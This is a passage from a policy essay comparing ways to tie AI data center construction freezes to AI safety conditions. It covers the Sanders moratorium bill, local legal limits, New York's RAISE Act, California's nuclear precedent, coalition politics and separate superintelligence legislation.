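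The bill would also require the Commerce Department, from the day it became law, to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without laws comparable to those in section 3(b). Few countries, if any, have laws covering all eight subjects, and the United States wouldn't have them either on the first day. The export section has no termination clause of its own, so the ban would probably remain if Congress ended the freeze without mentioning exports.

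### Legal limits on towns and states

A town that copied section 3(b) couldn't expect a court to uphold it. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) explains that a permanent local ban on data centers would almost certainly fail, because towns generally can't exclude a legal land use. Towns instead adopt moratoria to give themselves time to write rules. State laws differ and courts have issued few rulings on data centers so far, but they often require a moratorium's length to be reasonable, which seems to mean about 12 months.

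A moratorium "until AI is safe" has no end date, and its purpose may lie outside a city's powers. In June 2026 a developer sued the city of Eagan, Minnesota, over a moratorium on large electrical service. The developer argued that the city couldn't regulate electricity demand because Minnesota had given that authority to its utility commission. If a city can't regulate the electricity going into a data center, it would have a hard time claiming authority over how the AI models inside behave.

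Towns also need a task they can finish during the moratorium. A planning board can write a noise rule in six months, but it can't do alignment research. The Legal 500 says it is not yet clear how courts will treat a town that doesn't finish the work it listed for a moratorium, but that judges will probably suspect the moratorium is a permanent ban.

Some AI safety supporters have suggested adding a sentence to a county's data center ban to forbid companies from offering untested AI models in that county. A court would probably strike it down. Supporters hope the fight would make people ask what an untested model is, so the proposal is more a publicity plan than a release condition.

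States have more room because a legislature can regulate AI developers directly and can pass a building freeze without relying on zoning law. A governor acting alone has less room than a legislature. Governors Hochul and Kotek both worked through environmental permits, and a department that issues air and water pollution permits can't normally refuse one because of what an AI model might do.

Landowners can also ask for compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a temporary building moratorium does not automatically count as taking someone's property, so courts have to weigh the facts of each case. *Resolved*, a guide for student debaters, points out that the Court also suggested that a moratorium of more than a year deserves "special skepticism". Developers who have spent heavily on a site tend to have stronger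 claims, and the Sanders bill would stop many sites in the middle of construction.

Congress is in the best position to tie a construction freeze to AI safety. It can regulate both AI companies and data centers as interstate commerce, and it doesn't have to follow the local zoning custom of limiting freezes to 12 months. But state and local governments have traditionally controlled siting, so a national freeze would probably also face a challenge on that ground.

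### New York's freeze and the RAISE Act

New York deals with data centers and frontier AI separately. Hochul's executive order stops permits until the environmental study is finished. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which she signed in December 2025, regulates companies that develop frontier models and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The law can apply to a model trained in Texas if the company offers it to people in New York.

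Neither the freeze nor the RAISE Act is a conditional halt on AI. The freeze has no safety test, and the RAISE Act doesn't stop anyone from training a model or require state approval before release. The benefit of keeping them separate is that developers' safety duties will continue when permits resume, and would continue even if a court struck down the freeze.

If New York's legislators wanted a conditional halt, the RAISE Act would be a better place for it than the freeze. The act already defines which developers it covers and assigns a state office to receive their reports. Legislators would need to add a trigger, a test for resuming, and the power to stop a training run, at least for companies under the state's jurisdiction.

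### California's nuclear law

California has had a construction freeze with a technical release condition since 1976, when it passed a law barring new nuclear plants until the state's Energy Commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of high-level nuclear waste. The law exempted plants already under construction. In 1978 the commission found that the condition had not been met, and it still has not been.

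Two utilities challenged the law, and the case reached the Supreme Court in 1983 as *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. Federal law leaves the radiation safety of nuclear plants to the federal government, so California couldn't have frozen construction to protect against radiation. The state argued that its purpose was economic, because plants with nowhere to put their waste might have to shut down and leave customers to pay the costs. The Court accepted this explanation, declined to search for the legislators' real motives, and upheld the law.

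A state that wanted a similar law for AI could currently be more open about its purpose, because Congress hasn't reserved AI safety for the federal government as it did nuclear safety. If Congress did, the state might try the economic argument that utility customers may end up paying for unused power lines if regulators later ban the models a data center was built for. That case would be weaker than California's, because every reactor produces waste, while many data centers will never train a frontier model.

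California gave up few plants by keeping its law, because American utilities ordered no new reactors for nearly three decades after 1978. When interest in nuclear power returned, other states began to repeal or relax their versions. Wisconsin repealed its law in 2016. Kentucky replaced its requirement for permanent disposal in 2017 with a requirement for a storage plan. West Virginia repealed its law in 2022, and Illinois decided in 2023 to allow small reactors. These states acted while no permanent disposal site was open for any of their waste. *Resolved* counts eight states that still restrict new nuclear plants, most of them with conditions attached.

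The condition also didn't solve the problem of nuclear waste disposal. Nuclear power customers have paid into a federal disposal fund that holds more than $40 billion, but Nevada fought the planned site at Yucca Mountain and the federal government stopped funding it. The utilities couldn't meet the condition by spending more money, because the decision wasn't theirs. AI companies would have more control over a safety condition, since they employ many of the researchers who would have to meet it.

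This precedent suggests that a technical condition can survive in court but may not last in legislatures, which gave up the condition when enough people wanted the plants. AI companies would be pressing to build from the first month of a freeze.

### Should people worried about AI support a freeze?

Purser thinks Sanders is sincere about the dangers of AI but objects to his bill combining them with other issues. In her Asterisk essay, she calls the conditions a "progressive policy grab bag" and argues that putting so many problems in one bill makes Congress less likely to deal with any of them. If each of the eight requirements independently had an 80% chance of passing, the chance of all eight passing would be about 17%.

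That figure understates the package's chances because votes in Congress aren't independent. A member who cares about union jobs may accept AI review in exchange for them, so a package can pass even when its parts would have failed separately. But a member who strongly opposes one of the eight parts may vote against the whole package.

One of Purser's readers defends the bill as coalition building. People who joined out of concern for their water or jobs would hear about the risks of advanced AI from someone who took those concerns seriously. The reader compares this with the movement to build more housing, in which developers, socialists and libertarians work together even though some of them detest each other.

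Comparing supporters of a data center freeze to a pro-housing coalition is useful, but it leaves out how a freeze ends. A socialist and a developer can both be happy with the same new apartment building, and neither has to do anything more once it is finished. Supporters of a freeze agree only about starting it. Once the state solves the problem with electricity rates, ratepayers have what they wanted, but people worried about superintelligence still don't.

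It's also hard to tell which of the bill's goals its supporters consider essential. In a February statement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders listed land, water and electricity first, then jobs, then loss of control of AI, and Purser took this order as a sign of what really drives the proposal. In March, the office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* described the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". At Food & Water Watch's November press conference, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about energy costs, the grid, air and water. If Congress had to drop some of the bill's requirements, members who had campaigned on electric bills would probably not fight hardest to keep AI review.

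A critic replying to Purser at Asterisk called the bill, with its ban on chip exports, "the closest thing to a pause anyone in office is offering". Purser agreed that it would slow AI at least a little if it could pass. But she asked why the United States should use its power over chips to make other countries adopt American labor and environmental policies, and said she would rather use export controls on their own as a safety tool. Her argument is stronger, because a government in Europe or Asia might agree to test frontier models in return for chips but is much less likely to accept American rules on union labor in its data centers.

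Critics on the forum LessWrong worry more about politics than drafting. Many of them want a treaty against superintelligence, which will need support from both parties. They think that if voters associate AI safety with left-wing politics and weak arguments about water, every later proposal will be easier to dismiss. Others on the forum answer that opponents of data centers have been much better at winning than AI safety advocates, and that it would be foolish not to join them.

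Masley has a related worry that voters may see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on AI companies than one who wants to regulate frontier models. A politician who has backed a freeze can then say he has done something about AI, and anyone who later proposes a safety bill has to explain why another measure is needed. Freezes may also push computing into smaller buildings, which would make training runs harder to find.

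There is little sign of this crowding out so far. New York got both a freeze and the RAISE Act. In Congress, Sanders has sponsored both a freeze and a ban on superintelligence, and members of both parties have introduced other safety bills. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) describes two of them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, and the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses catastrophic risk. But bills are easy to introduce, and Masley worries about what voters will demand after a freeze passes. No national freeze has passed yet.

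The Sanders bill pairs a national freeze with export controls, a combination that Masley said might be good policy, though he would presumably prefer the bill without its other conditions on foreign countries.

AI Now wants a simpler national freeze with a time limit, so that states, towns and utility commissions can write their own rules. It also wants a clause stopping federal agencies from overriding local decisions on land, water and utilities. Because the freeze would end on a set date, no one would have to decide when AI is safe. This suits AI Now's goal of local control better than the goal of halting construction until researchers solve alignment. AI Now also lists the Sanders bill as a strong example, although that bill has no end date.

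### Asking for safety evidence before connecting the power

A different proposal would replace the freeze with a safety check at each site. Before a very large data center could connect to the grid, its operator would have to disclose whether it would train frontier models there, who its main customers were, and how it could shut the site down in an emergency. A separate safety authority would check the answers, so the utility wouldn't need to know anything about AI. The utility would wait for the authority's approval, much as it waits for an electrical inspector before switching on a new building.

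Utilities already ask some customers what their computers do. Hydro-Québec has a special category for cryptocurrency miners, who must be ready to cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. If a customer asks for an ordinary connection and Hydro-Québec finds mining at the site within five years, it can charge the customer differently.

This proposal addresses one weakness in section 3(b), because the check could cover training and internal use before any product is ready for release. It also improves on a general freeze, because a site that runs hospital records wouldn't have to wait for alignment research.

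But the same chips can train models or run them, so an operator could say a site will serve customers and then start training there a year later. The authority would need to check again after approval. Companies could also avoid the grid by running their own gas turbines, and sites already connected would be exempt unless lawmakers included them. The authority would still have to decide what evidence of safety is sufficient. A state utility commission might need a new law before it could ask for any of this, since its existing powers usually concern rates and reliability.

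### Joint conditions

The most direct way to combine the two kinds of condition is to end a state or national freeze only when data centers have met the environmental conditions and developers have passed a safety test. This would be stricter than section 3(b), which requires only laws.

The difficulty starts when the environmental work is done. Suppose again that this work takes 12 months, while the safety condition takes 60 months on average to meet, with the same chance of being met each month. The freeze would then last about 61 months on average, and the safety condition alone would keep it in place for 49 of them.

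Many allies would have no reason to keep supporting the freeze through those four years. Households whose bills had stopped rising would gain nothing from the extra time, construction unions would want the jobs, and towns like Umatilla would want the tax revenue. Companies could split the coalition sooner by offering generous terms on power and water and then asking why the freeze was still in place.

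Some groups probably would stay. The Common Dreams piece, from a partner organization of Food & Water Watch, supports a ban on superintelligence as well as a freeze. It also describes Senator Chuck Schumer calling the Ratepayer Protection Act a "fraud" and rallying Democrats to kill it. *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (American Journal News, 2026) reports that the bill would have required state utility commissions to hold hearings on who pays for data centers, but not to adopt any rules. So at least some allies will turn down a weak offer on their own main issue. However, most House Democrats had voted for the bill, and nobody has tested how the coalition would respond to a strong offer.

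Conversely, if researchers solved alignment first, people who had joined over AI safety would have little reason to keep fighting for community vetoes and union labor. Masley would leave at once, because he thinks most towns would choose to allow data centers if they understood the costs and benefits.

### A freeze used to pass a safety law

Lawmakers could instead use the freeze as pressure to pass a separate safety law. Construction would resume when the law passed, but the law would stay in force and determine which models developers could train. Section 3(b) is close to this design, but its safety requirement covers only products before release.

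The federal government did something similar with oil drilling after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, when the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the order, and the department issued a new one. It lifted the freeze in October, about seven weeks early, after adopting new safety rules that stayed in force after the freeze ended. Engineers already knew a good deal about how to make a well safer, which helped. A safety law for AI would have to deal with questions that nobody can answer yet, so it would need a process for judging new evidence as well as a list of required equipment.

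Allies would have to stay together for much less time, perhaps a year or two. They would also have a better reason to stay if Congress put the electricity and safety rules in the same law, because no group would get what it wanted before the others. If Congress passed the electricity rules separately, many ratepayers would leave the coalition once those rules became law. This is an argument for the bundling that Purser dislikes, though two subjects would be easier to hold together than eight.

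The freeze would give AI companies a strong reason to negotiate. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), an opinion piece that opposes both of Sanders's bills, cites Cleanview's count of nine states whose governors have imposed or promised a pause. Together, these states have 41% of the country's planned data center capacity. But Heffernan also reports that Goldman Sachs expects the halts to be short, and companies that expect to wait only a few months won't give up much.

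They would also push for the weakest law that would end the freeze. Congress could pass something like the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced systems and require developers to hand over material such as code and training data (LegisTrack, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). That would be useful, but measuring risk doesn't by itself stop a dangerous training run. Once building resumed, safety advocates would lose their leverage to ask for more.

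A deal could also turn the allies against each other. If the companies offered to accept a strict federal safety law in exchange for Congress overriding every state and local freeze, many people worried about superintelligence would agree, and they might be right to. The environmental groups would lose most of what they had won. AI Now's clause protecting local decisions would prevent such a trade, so environmental groups have good reason to insist on it early.

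### Two independent laws

The third design has one law for data centers and another for advanced AI, each with its own release condition. Sanders has introduced such a pair. He and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, and the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees at several AI companies support it.

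| | Data center bill | Superintelligence bill |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Training or modifying AI systems at or above 10^25 operations |
| What ends the stop | Congress passes laws on eight subjects and ends the freeze | A new federal department is fully staffed and has issued safety rules |
| Safety check afterwards | Approval before release | Approval before release, plus monitoring throughout a system's life |
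| What never resumes | Nothing | Development of superintelligence |
| House cosponsors by November | 20 | 12 |

The superintelligence bill applies to training, so it covers the internal use that section 3(b) may miss. According to Scripps News, it would also require developers of advanced AI to obtain a federal charter, let regulators inspect their models and buildings, and make employees available to regulators. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

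Even this bill doesn't make alignment the test for ending its pause. A president could shorten the pause by filling the new department quickly and having it issue lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving a few jobs empty. The stricter safety decisions would come later, when the department reviewed each model. The ban on superintelligence has no release condition, so if researchers learned how to build it safely, Congress would have to pass another law to allow it.

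With separate laws for the construction freeze and the limits on AI training, no group would have to stay in the coalition after getting what it wanted. If power and water rules were finished in 2028, the freeze could end and the training limits would remain. A ratepayer could support the freeze without having an opinion about the training limits.

The drawback is that the safety law needs its own majority, without counting on support from people who are angry about their electric bills. Neither version of the superintelligence bill had received a hearing by early November. A freeze might pass years before a training cap does, and a cap might never pass.

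Two separate laws are still the best choice for anyone whose main concern is catastrophe. Joint conditions work only if the coalition holds together for years after most of its members have got what they wanted, and they stop training runs only indirectly, by stopping construction. If a national freeze looked likely to pass anyway, it would make sense for safety advocates to use it to get a safety law through Congress. The law should cover training and internal use, and they should get it passed before construction resumes.
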